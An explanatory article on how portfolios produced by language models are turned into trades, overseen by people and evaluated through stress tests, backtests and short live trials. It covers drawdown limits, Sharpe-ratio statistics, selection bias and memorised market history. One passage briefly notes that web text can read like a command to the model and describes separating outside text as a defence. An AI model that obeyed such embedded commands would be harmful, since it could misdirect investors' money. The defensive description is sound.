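# Human oversight and stress testing of investment portfolios generated by language models

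## How a language model's allocation becomes a live trade

An investment portfolio is the set of assets that a person or institution holds, and an allocation specifies each asset's weight, or share of the money. Fund managers have long set those weights using forecasts and optimisation software. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to prompts, can now produce an allocation in seconds from a page of prices and headlines. Some retail brokers also let AI agents (language models with access to outside tools) send the resulting orders without a person approving each one.

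Most evidence on automated execution still comes from simulations and dry runs, according to the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026). In *PORTBENCH*, for example, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) replay language models' portfolios through past crises and apply a pass-or-fail rule to the losses. They warn against live use without "rigorous human oversight" and add that a pass does not certify safety. What can go wrong when an allocation that did well in a test starts trading real money? What must human oversight consist of, and why does passing a stress test not show that a system is fit for use?

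### From prompt to order

Suppose an investor holds 40 shares of a stock fund at $100 each, 80 shares of a bond fund at $50 each, and $2,000 in cash. The portfolio is worth $10,000, and the weights are 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

The investor's software first gathers data and puts it in a prompt. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) includes a shortened example from its live trading trial. The full prompt contains the date, recent closing prices for each share, headlines, the account's earlier weights and the permitted assets. It also sets the goal of beating a baseline such as equal weighting, which divides the money equally among all eligible assets. PortBench's prompts contain more numbers, including 60 trading days of prices, interest rates, and tables of how closely the assets move together.

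Errors enter here as stale prices, headlines about the wrong company, or web text that reads like a command to the model. Code can stop some of them. For example, LiveTradeBench's news collector drops articles without a valid timestamp. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trading agent of the same name that runs on a practice account at live market prices. The briefing for the agent's nightly review separates outside text from the rest to keep the model from mistaking it for instructions.

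The model then replies with weights, say 50 per cent stocks, 30 per cent bonds and 20 per cent cash. LiveTradeBench requires a single block of JSON, a text format that programs can read, containing a short explanation and weights that sum to 1. Code parses and validates the reply before applying it to the account. This check can catch weights that sum to 1.1 or a fund that is not on the list, but it does not assess whether the weights are sensible, so 100 per cent in one share would pass. To catch that, a person or program must compare the weights with a mandate, the written statement of the portfolio's goals, permitted assets and risk limits.

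Arithmetic is a subtler source of error. Allocation software often needs a covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of assets varies together, which has 900 entries for 30 assets. In *FinSkillBench*, a set of investment tasks for AI agents, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) explain that a model writing out such a table alters the last few digits, which changes the optimal allocation. Their solution is to have validated scripts read the numbers directly from the source, so the model never has to write them out.

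Code next turns the weights into orders. If V is the value of the whole portfolio, w an asset's target weight and p its price, then

target holding = V × w / p

and the order is the target holding minus the current one. For the stock fund, 10,000 × 0.50 / 100 gives 50 shares, so the investor buys 10. For the bond fund the target is 60 shares, so the investor sells 20. The sequence matters too. The instructions to the model in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark of trading agents on stock markets, put sales before purchases so that the account does not run out of cash. They also hold back 1 to 3 per cent for fees, rounding and the spread between buying and selling prices.

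A mistake at this point still loses no money. A pre-trade limit, a rule in code that blocks an order before it reaches the market, can catch a slip that turns 10 shares into 1,000. AllPath caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, and the agent cannot bypass these caps. A person can also review the order at this stage. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) calls the model's proposal a "decision object" D, which a function Λ, representing approval rules, limits and supervisory checks, maps to the executed action q. Two systems with similar D can therefore trade at very different speeds and scales. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) identifies the engineering difficulty as building checks that the model cannot bypass and that do not delay execution too much.

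The broker then executes the orders unless its own limits block them, and prices can move before the orders fill. PortBench's replay fills each order at the next market close after the decision and charges 0.05 per cent in commission and 0.10 per cent for slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price obtained. On the $2,000 of trades above, that comes to $3. LiveTradeBench leaves out such costs, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge may overstate returns, especially for strategies that trade often. Once an order has filled, withdrawing approval cannot undo it, and the investor can only trade again at the new price. A kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops new ones, does not reverse filled ones.

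After that, a person or program has to monitor the portfolio, because price changes move its weights away from their targets. Rebalancing means trading back to the targets or asking the model for new ones, which restarts the sequence. In AllPath, code that doesn't use a model checks positions against written rules every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. A person reading the alerts may notice a problem the rules don't cover, but needs records to trace its cause. *The New Quant* (2025), an earlier survey, recommends keeping research separate from order routing and logging prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls for audit.

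### Return, drawdown and the Sharpe ratio

The returns below are hypothetical and cover four months. Cash earns nothing, trading is free, and the investor rebalances to 50/30/20 at the end of each month.

| Month | Stock fund | Bond fund | Cash | Portfolio return | Value | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | 0% | 0% | +3.0% | $10,300 | 0% |
| 2 | −20% | +2% | 0% | −9.4% | $9,332 | 9.4% |
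| 3 | −4% | +1% | 0% | −1.7% | $9,173 | 10.9% |
| 4 | +10% | −1% | 0% | +4.7% | $9,604 | 6.8% |

The portfolio's return is the sum of each asset's weight times its return. For the second month that is 0.50 × (−20) + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 0 = −9.4 per cent. Drawdown is the fall in the portfolio's value from its previous peak, here $10,300. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall, 10.9 per cent in month 3. No single month lost 10 per cent, and the investor is down only 4.0 per cent over the four months. Equal weighting over the same months has a maximum drawdown of 6.9 per cent and a final loss of 2.2 per cent. PortBench counts the starting value as a possible peak, so a portfolio that falls from its first day also has a drawdown.

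The Sharpe ratio is return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, both annualised. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, and the risk-free rate is what an investor could earn without taking risk. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, calls the ratio the industry standard for measuring risk-adjusted return. From daily data, Zhao and colleagues compute it as

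Sharpe ratio = (252 × r̄ − r_f) / (√252 × s)

where r̄ is the mean daily return after costs, s is the standard deviation of daily returns, and r_f is the annual risk-free rate, which they fix at 4 per cent. The number 252 stands for the trading days in a year. A portfolio that returns 10 per cent a year with a volatility of 12 per cent has a ratio of (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5.

As Kidd points out, the Sharpe ratio penalises large gains as well as large losses. Its negative values are also uninformative. If two portfolios both fall 6 percentage points short of the risk-free rate, with volatilities of 10 and 20 per cent, their ratios are −0.6 and −0.3, so the more volatile one looks better. The ratio also does not depend on the order of returns. If the four monthly returns in the table had come in the order −9.4, +4.7, −1.7 and +3.0 per cent, the final value and the Sharpe ratio would be the same,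 but the maximum drawdown would be 9.4 per cent.

That difference can decide whether an allocation passes or fails. A risk profile is an investor's stated limits on risky holdings and losses. PortBench's conservative profile allows at most 40 per cent in stocks and cryptocurrency and a drawdown of at most 10 per cent. Its balanced profile raises these limits to 65 and 20 per cent. The 50/30/20 allocation fits the balanced profile but breaks both conservative limits. If the months had come in the other order, it would have met the conservative drawdown limit.

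A backtest makes the same calculations on past market data, as if the strategy had been trading at the time. A stress window is a past period of market trouble on which a strategy is replayed, and a stress gate is a pass-or-fail rule for the results in those windows. A portfolio passes PortBench's gate only if it stays within its profile's drawdown limit in every window. Backtests of language models have a particular weakness called look-ahead leakage, the use of knowledge that was not available at the simulated date. It can come from a careless date filter or from the model's training data. A model trained on accounts of the March 2020 market crash is not really forecasting when a backtest places it in February 2020.

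### Testing, validation and certification

BSI, the British standards body, lists testing, validation and certification as separate functions within conformity assessment, which shows whether something meets specified requirements.

Anyone may run a diagnostic test, including the system's builder, and the resulting measurement, such as a drawdown of 10.9 per cent, does not by itself commit anybody to a decision. Validating an investment model means judging whether the system suits its intended use, and the validator must be independent of the builder and free to reject the system. The validator would want to know whether the test prompt matches the live one, whether the model's training covered the test period, and how the assumed trading costs compare with the broker's real ones.

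Certification is more formal. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a page from the former International Accreditation Forum, uses the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000: "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that something has been shown to meet specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, repeats the standard's caution that an attestation gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. ISO (2020) groups its terms by stage, starting with establishing the facts, then review, decision and attestation, and finally surveillance. The terms added in that edition include "independence" and "expiry".

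For a system that allocates money, certification would be an independent body's finding that a defined system meets a stated standard for a stated use, with later checks to keep the finding valid. It would need:

- A published standard, with the pass mark set before the test.
- An independent assessor, whose finding the builder cannot overrule.
- A fixed system version, which covers the model, the prompts, the data feeds, the order code and the limits. In AllPath the name of the model is a configuration setting, so one edited line can put a different model behind the same approval screen.
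- A stated scope of use: which assets, what size of account, which risk profile, how often it trades. Bek and colleagues score mandate monitoring, rebalancing and stress testing as separate tasks, and a finding on one of them would not extend to the others.
- Checks after release, with an expiry date and a way to withdraw the certificate.

A public benchmark can help with the first of these because its rules are open to anyone. A score on it does not lock in the version an investor will run, or provide for checks once that version is trading.

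### Human in the loop and human on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an allocation or order before it takes effect, while a human on the loop lets the system act alone but monitors it and can intervene. AllPath has a setting for each. A trading rule set to "confirm" queues its order for approval, and one set to "auto" executes the order within the risk caps. A third setting, "notify", only sends a message.

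Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop trading can both fail when the investor is not paying attention. In the loop, each order needs the investor's approval, so an urgent sale may wait for hours in a falling market while the investor sleeps. On the loop, orders go out without approval, and a bad purchase may fill before anyone has read the alert.

Approvers and monitors also need different things. An approver needs the relevant facts when deciding. AllPath's approval screen, for example, shows the price when the rule fired, the current price, the estimated number of shares and whether the market is open. A monitor needs timely alerts, the authority to act on them, and a working kill switch.

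A system can also switch from acting without approval to requiring it. The AllPath agent proposes changes to its own trading rules, and the software can either hold them for approval or apply them as soon as they pass checks in code. If it is set to apply them automatically, a drawdown beyond a set threshold makes the software require approval until a person resets it.

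## What surviving three past crises can and cannot prove

PortBench's stress gate tests portfolios on three periods: the 2015 fall in Chinese shares, the COVID crash of 2020 and the market decline of 2022. Elementary probability shows that passing all three can rule out little, because three results are a very small sample.

### Three passes and no failures

Let p be the chance that the portfolio breaks its drawdown limit in any one crisis. It survives one crisis with probability 1 − p, and n independent crises with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so one can solve for the p that would make it a 1-in-20 fluke:

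(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three windows, 0.05^(1/3) is about 0.37, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is about 63 per cent. Three passes are too few to rule out a failure rate that high, though the bound is not a forecast that the portfolio will fail that often.

| Straight passes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
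| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% |

The bound first drops below 5 per cent at 59 straight passes. PortBench's market data run from 2015 to 2025, and those years do not contain 59 separate crises.

The calculation assumes that crises are independent and that p is the same each time. Neither assumption holds in markets. A portfolio with similar holdings in 2020 and 2022 has some of the same weaknesses in both windows, so the second pass is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be. If all three windows tested exactly the same weakness, three passes would count as one and the bound would rise to 95 per cent. Crises also differ in kind. Zhao and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the language models' portfolios had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in the 2020 window, a crash followed by a rebound, but none did in the long decline of 2022. If the next crisis resembles none of the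 windows, the past failure rate may be a poor guide to the future one.

The bound is too harsh in one respect, because it ignores how far below the loss limit a portfolio stayed in each crisis. Under a 20 per cent limit, a portfolio that lost 8 per cent and one that lost 19.9 per cent have the same pass record. A reviewer who sees the actual drawdowns has good reason to trust the first more.

### Choosing the winner from many candidates

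The bound also assumes that somebody picked the portfolio before the test, but a developer may try many models and prompts and keep whatever passes. Suppose a portfolio whose weights reflect no useful judgement about risk passes each crisis window with probability 0.7, independently of the others. It passes all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so about 10 of 30 such portfolios would pass by luck.

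Much worse portfolios can also pass. A portfolio that fails in 63 per cent of crises has a 5 per cent chance of surviving all three, but if 30 such portfolios are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 79 per cent. An investor who sees only the survivor and applies the 63 per cent bound to it will be badly misled. For the unskilled candidates above, the test would need 18 independent windows to bring the chance that any of the 30 passes by luck below 5 per cent.

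Selection inflates Sharpe ratios in the same way. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. Their method first works out SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled trials would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then the probability

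DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + (g₄ − 1) SR² / 4) )

where SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T the number of returns, g₃ their skewness (how lopsided they are) and g₄ their kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). A short record, a tendency to large losses or a long list of trials all lower the result.

With one year of data, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 1, so the best of 30 independent, unskilled strategies would have a ratio of about 2.1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) warn in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* that, with five years of daily data, the best of about 45 variations is likely to show a ratio of 1.0 by chance. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a trading study, logged 545 trials but had only 139 test days. To beat chance, a strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualised, which is far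 above what any of the study's strategies achieved.

A second correction examines the selection process itself. Overfitting means fitting a strategy to accidents of the past data, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define its probability as the chance that the best strategy in one part of the data falls below the median in the rest. To estimate it, a researcher

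1. puts the returns of every strategy tried side by side and cuts the history into an even number of blocks, say 16;
2. takes half of the blocks, finds the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio there, and ranks it among all the strategies in the other half;
3. repeats this for every way of choosing half the blocks, which for 16 blocks is 12,870;
4. counts the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ended up below the median.

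Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices that contained no pattern. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the estimated probability of overfitting was 55 per cent. When they added a real monthly effect to the prices, the probability fell to 13 per cent, but the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, so the ratio alone would hardly have distinguished the two cases.

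The method needs the full list of trials, and leaving out failed ones makes the result look better than it is. It also cannot detect wrong trading costs or market changes that the data don't cover. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) adds that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtest engine.

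Language models make it easy to run many trials. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had two models propose and revise trading strategies, about a hundred per search. In some searches, the software used the formula for SR₀ to adjust the pass mark as the number and spread of the trials changed. Of 37 such searches, 36 ended with no strategy good enough to report, while all 16 searches without the adjustment ended with one that was. On data outside the search period, neither kind of search produced a Sharpe ratio distinguishable from zero.

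Many of Gençay's candidates were near-copies, so a hundred of them behaved like six to eight independent trials. By the formula, the bar is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 independent trials but about 1.4 for seven, so counting every candidate can reject too many. Researchers also disagree about which trials to include. Bailey and colleagues would count only the end result of each guided search, whereas Gençay counts every backtest along the way.

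Strict gates can also reject strategies that work. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, planted weak but real signals among 40 simulated strategies. In one setting, choosing the strategy with the best past Sharpe ratio picked a false one 24 per cent of the time. A gate that included the deflated Sharpe ratio picked no false ones, but it accepted a strategy in only 4.7 per cent of runs. Zheng compared the gate with a random rule that accepted strategies equally rarely, and 20 per cent of that rule's picks were false, so the gate's accuracy did not come only from accepting so few. The gate had no benefit when the signals were strong.

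### One year is too short to compare Sharpe ratios

One of PortBench's aggressive-profile portfolios had a Sharpe ratio of 1.034 in 2024, compared with 0.710 for an equally weighted portfolio. Could chance alone explain the gap of 0.324?

The usual test comes from J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie, with a correction by Christoph Memmel. For T returns, Sharpe ratios per period S₁ and S₂, and a correlation ρ between the two portfolios' returns, the standard error of the difference is

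SE = √( [2 − 2ρ + ½(S₁² + S₂² − 2ρ² S₁S₂)] / T )

Daily Sharpe ratios are tiny, here about 0.065 and 0.045, so the part in S₁ and S₂ hardly matters. For annualised ratios and Y years of data the formula reduces to

SE ≈ √( 2(1 − ρ) / Y )

Assume a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two portfolios drawn from the same list of assets. One year then gives a standard error of √0.2, or 0.447, and the gap is only 0.7 standard errors. The usual 5 per cent significance requires 1.96. Solving for Y gives

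Y = 2(1 − ρ) × (1.96 / 0.324)² ≈ 7.3 years

Even that is optimistic, because a test on 7.3 years of data would detect a true gap of 0.324 only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detection would take about 15 years. The time needed depends heavily on the correlation between the portfolios, because portfolios that move together share most of their chance movements. Reaching significance would take nine months at a correlation of 0.99 and 37 years at 0.5.

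O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, criticises researchers for overlooking this. One well-known example, from Ledoit and Wolf (2008), *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, compares two hedge funds over ten years. O'Connor calculated the correlation between the funds as zero and judged the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, unusably low. By the approximation above, ten years at zero correlation give the same standard error as one year at 0.9. Ledoit and Wolf point out that the usual test is invalid when returns have fat tails or depend on earlier returns. Market returns commonly do both, so the 0.7 is also approximate.

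Another problem with the gap is that 1.034 is the highest of the 30 Sharpe ratios that Zhao and colleagues report for 2024. With a standard error of 0.447, the best of just three independent portfolios with no true advantage would lead by 0.38 on average. According to O'Connor, weak tests make this worse because an analyst who fails to find significance for a good portfolio moves on to others, and each attempt is another chance of a false discovery.

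### Why a failure can be worth more than a pass

A risk manager might answer that stress tests exist to find faults and that nobody should infer a failure rate from them. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2026) lists assessing vulnerabilities first among the purposes of stress testing, which gives this view some support.

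A single failure in a past crisis disproves the claim that a portfolio stays within its loss limit in a crisis, which no number of passes could prove. Under PortBench's balanced profile, the portfolio run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a drawdown of 6.56 per cent in normal times, the smallest of the ten language models that Zhao and colleagues tested. In the COVID window it lost 22.19 per cent, the most of any, and broke the 20 per cent limit. This failure is no better than a pass for estimating how often the portfolio would fail, since one failure in three windows is compatible with failure rates from about 2 to 86 per cent. But it also gives the developer a dated case to investigate, with holdings and trades to trace.

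A failure still needs checking, because a stale price or a wrong cost assumption in the replay can cause one. If the developer rewrites the prompt until the portfolio passes the COVID window, that pass is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, because the developer has fitted the prompt to that window.

The argument is of little help to someone who wants to rely on a pass. Soleimani's list of purposes also includes deciding whether capital is adequate, and an investor who funds a portfolio because it passed is making a similar judgement. The failure rate matters for that judgement, and finding no fault is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

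### Designs that make a pass stronger

Testing a portfolio against more past periods helps if they expose different weaknesses. Surviving three more sharp falls in share prices would tighten the zero-failure bound, but the portfolio would still be untested against, say, a long fall in bond prices.

Hypothetical shocks can fill such gaps. If bonds lose 10 per cent, the 50/30/20 allocation to stocks, bonds and cash reaches a 20 per cent loss limit only when stocks fall 34 per cent (0.50 × 34 + 0.30 × 10 = 20). Working backwards from the limit lets a reviewer judge whether a fall of that size is plausible, whereas replaying a past crisis shows only the losses from that crisis.

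Language models can write the scenarios, but a person should decide how severe they are. Soleimani had two models invent recessions for the G7 economies and found that the severity depended mainly on the prompt. Removing the severity ranges from the prompt made one model's recession 1.6 percentage points milder. A developer could therefore make the test easier, even by accident, by wording the prompt differently.

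The pass mark should also be fixed before testing. If a portfolio loses 10.9 per cent against a limit of 10, reviewers may be tempted to justify raising the limit to 12. Gençay put the parameters, the measures of success and the decision rules in a versioned document before the first run, so any later change would be visible.

Testing a strategy on data its developer has not used guards against fitting the strategy to the test. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) developed a trading rule on 24 stocks and decided in advance that it would trade against its predictions. They then tried it on 82 other stocks, which they had set aside before looking at any results, and it failed to beat equal weighting. Trading with the predictions instead did no better. They labelled that second attempt exploratory and kept the first failure as their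 main result.

Setting data aside to test a strategy has limits in finance. Bailey and colleagues note that experienced researchers already know how markets behaved in the reserved period and may unintentionally design for it. A language model may also have read about that period in training. Bailey and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb of at least 1,000 observations, which means about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. Once the developer changes the strategy in response to the test result, the reserved data lose their value, and the next version needs new data.

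## Replayed history compared with live trading

Look-ahead leakage is hard to detect from a backtest's return. If a language model buys shares in a replay of March 2020, the return is the same whether the purchase came from a good forecast or from training data showing that the US market reached a new high by August.

*Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model on market history it may have seen in training to time travel. The paper introduces DeepFund, a trial in which models trade only on data from after their training cutoff, the date at which their training text ends. DeepFund uses paper trading, which is trading with simulated money at market prices.

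### How the future enters a backtest

Unlike other trading systems, a language model may remember from its training data how prices moved in the period being replayed. *StockBench* (2025), a benchmark of stock-trading agents, reports that GPT-5 could correctly describe Apple's 2021 share price trend with web search switched off. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this recall by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, with no market data in the prompt. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For dates after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 for 2022 and the small Llama 3.2 3B only 0.06, so a leakage check on one model is weak evidence about another.

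Careless dating of news leaks future information into a backtest even if the model's training data contained none. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, which pairs a headline from 16:05 with the closing price from 16:00. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought a stock after good company results or forecasts and bet against it after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is 0.01 per cent) when Wang matched headlines by date and traded from close to close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening price.

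A search tool can also return pages from after the simulated date. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-6 Astra agent that limited its web search to pages from before 24 March 2026. The search still returned a page dated 2 July with Tesla's actual second-quarter deliveries. The paper's remedy is an archive that keeps every version of a document with the time it became available, and tools that block anything later than the simulated date.

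The list of eligible stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. An equally weighted portfolio of them gained 40.1 per cent in 2020, compared with 17.2 per cent for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Part of any agent's 2020 return on that list comes from the hindsight used to select the companies.

A reviewer can test for some of these leaks without calling the model again. Wang's software replays an agent's recorded answers on a copy of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If any prompt from before that day changes, future data have leaked into it. The agents traded only every fifth day, and the software missed every one-day leak that Wang planted in the 2026 runs when the test days were at fixed points in the period. It caught all 48 planted leaks when the test days were moved to days on which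 the agents traded. This check cannot detect what the model has memorized, which requires recall questions like those above.

### Does memory produce the profits?

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o before and after the model's training cutoff of October 2023. It compared two half-year periods with similar market gains, 13.8 per cent in 2021 and 13.4 per cent in 2024. In the later period the agents' returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower and their Sharpe ratios 51 to 62 per cent lower.

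Leakage could explain that drop, but there are other possible explanations. The two periods had similar market returns, but they may have differed in which kinds of stocks rose and how smoothly prices moved. Half a year is also a short period for estimating a Sharpe ratio, and the five agents' results are far from independent because they shared one model and one market.

A second experiment in the same study altered the news, prices and indicators in the prompts for ten well-known stocks. Between 69 and 82 per cent of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This suggests that the agents were reciting from memory, although an agent that ignored most of its prompt for some other reason would produce the same result.

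Hiding names and dates allows a cleaner comparison, because the market period stays the same. Wang ran agents through 2020, 2022 and 2026 in two versions, one with real names and dates and the other with codes (such as S01) and day numbers. Over 43 matched pairs, the runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average. They took more market risk in 38 of the pairs, and their stock picking was no better. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, which had strong recall of 2022, made no better forecasts when the names were shown.

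These findings do not quite contradict *Profit Mirage*. Wang used newer models, a different prompt and a different set of agents. A model may also recognise the COVID crash from its shape alone, which would mean that both versions leak. *From Knowing to Doing* addresses this by hiding stock names, dates or both, then testing ten ways to recover the hidden identities. The evidence indicates that models remember past markets, and that how much this memory adds to returns depends on the model and the task. A backtest on data from before a model's training cutoff therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of the model's recall.

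### Longer periods and more stocks

A backtest can overstate an agent's performance for reasons other than leakage. Developers have often tested agents on a handful of famous stocks over less than a year. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, a paper for the KDD 2026 conference, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gains last. They first repeated a published test of FinMem, an agent with a store of past events, on Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem gained 61.8 per cent in the original report, but 19.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 per cent with GPT-4o in the repeat. Both repeat results were still well above the return from holding Tesla, which lost 20.5 per cent.

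They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and to stocks from the S&P 500's historical membership, including companies that later left the stock exchange. For 91 randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7 per cent a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent, which adds tools and chart reading, returned 4.5 per cent a year with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1 per cent a year. Both agents took too little risk in years when the market rose and too much in years when it fell.

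FinAgent's one good result was among stocks that had recently risen, where it returned 14.0 per cent a year, compared with 9.9 per cent for buying and holding. But its returns were so uneven that its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, against 0.38 for buying and holding. The experiment may well contain leakage, since GPT-4o's training data covered most of those years. Leakage would favour the agents, so it strengthens the negative finding. The experiment only tested the timing of trades in single stocks, not the balancing of a whole portfolio.

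GPT-4o is now old, but Wang's 91 runs give some evidence on newer models. Six models from four companies, among them Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, each managed up to ten stocks. Wang separated out the part of each return that came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, which an investor could have bought cheaply through index funds. The rest, called alpha, is the return that skill could explain. None of the 91 runs had an alpha distinguishable from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3 per cent a year. In the rising market of 2026, no model averaged more than 8.1 per cent, while SPY gained 12.1 per cent and a mechanical trend-following rule gained 19.0 per cent.

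All six models lost less than SPY in 2022, which an investor may value, but mainly because they held cash. Holding cash hurt their returns in 2020. In the runs without names or dates, the agents had 69 per cent of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14 per cent at the March low and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

The models were better at following instructions. When Wang added one sentence to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt asking for 30 per cent cash in uncertain or falling markets, the portfolio's share in stocks fell by 30.3 points on average and its maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points. Wang did not test any maker's largest model. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 78.9 out of 100 for gathering and reconciling evidence but 52.5 for building forecasts, so a model that researches well may not forecast well.

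### Trials on new data

DeepFund's nine models traded five large US stocks from 17 March to 17 April 2025, a period when the US announced heavy tariffs. Grok 3 mini gained 1.1 per cent and the other eight lost between 1.9 and 8.1 per cent. Seven of the nine did better than the S&P 500, which lost 6.9 per cent, but eight of the nine did worse than the buy-and-hold result calculated for each model. Grok started with about 60 per cent of its money in cash, while DeepSeek-V3 started with nearly 90 per cent invested. Because the market fell, that difference probably explains much of the gap between their results. Four of the models were released in April 2025, after the trial began, so part of their record was presumably a replay of very recent data.

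Voronina, Romanko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction*, compared a calm quarter with a volatile one. Twelve models each chose and weighted 20 stocks in each of the 11 sectors of the S&P 500. From January to March 2025, their portfolios often beat the sector indices on both return and Sharpe ratio, but from April to June many fell behind. Results improved when the models picked the stocks and conventional optimisation software set the weights, which makes this combination promising. However, all 132 portfolios covered the same two quarters, so the study tested only one calm market and one volatile one. The trial was also not live, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after both quarters had ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data run into January 2025, so they overlap with the first quarter.

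The largest reversal was in cryptocurrency trading. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 trading methods on 2025 data, then advanced the best of each type to paper trading on an exchange. All six methods that used language models lost money in the backtest, while 23 of the 24 conventional machine-learning methods made money, with the best two gaining 72 and 63 per cent. During paper trading, from 4 June to 21 September 2026, those two lost 9 and 33 per cent while Bitcoin rose 30 per cent. All five language-model methods that advanced made money. The one built on Alibaba's Qwen model gained 38 per cent, after losing 69 per cent in the backtest.

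The study also gives backtest results that appear to cover the same months as the paper trading, which helps separate the effect of the market from the effect of how the exchange filled orders. The method that had gained 63 per cent in 2025 lost 35 per cent in that backtest and 33 per cent in paper trading, so nearly all of its decline came from the change in the market. Qwen lost 11 per cent in the backtest and 38 per cent in paper trading. Differences in its answers from one run to the next may explain some of this much wider gap.

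*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) ran a year-long backtest and then four weeks of paper trading through a broker. After costs, the agents did better than defensive portfolios but did not clearly beat the index. Their allocations often failed to match their written analysis, by a similar margin in the backtest and in paper trading. The paper also describes *When Agents Trade*, an ongoing contest on live stock and cryptocurrency prices, in which agent design affected results more than the choice of language model. The contest's returns exclude transaction costs.

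PortBench's live run was the shortest, lasting 12 trading days from 16 to 31 July 2026. Zhao and colleagues collected 72 daily decisions from six models. They reported scores for each stage of the process instead of profits. The models scored 0.78 to 0.82 out of 1 for interpreting the market, but only 0.05 to 0.16 for how closely the amount they traded matched a reference portfolio.

The table lists each trial's length and the resulting standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio, using the earlier approximation that the standard error is 1 for a year of data.

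| Trial | Money | Length | Costs charged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shi and colleagues (DeepFund) | $100,000 per model, simulated | 24 trading days | None | 3.2 |
| Yu, Zhou and colleagues, paper stage | Simulated | 110 days | 0.05–0.10% per trade | 1.8 |
| Yu, Zhou and colleagues, final stage | Real | 29 days | Same exchange fees | 3.5 |
| Qu and Chen | Simulated, through a broker | 4 weeks | Commission, spread, financing | 3.6 |
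| Zhao and colleagues (PortBench) | Simulated | 12 trading days | Fixed rate per trade | 4.6 |

A Sharpe ratio would have needed to be above 6 over DeepFund's 24 days to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and Grok's was 0.51. Qwen's paper-trading ratio of 2.94, compared with 1.88 for Bitcoin, is encouraging but could easily be luck, especially since Qwen was the best of 14 methods. The real-money stage does not rank its entrants any more reliably.

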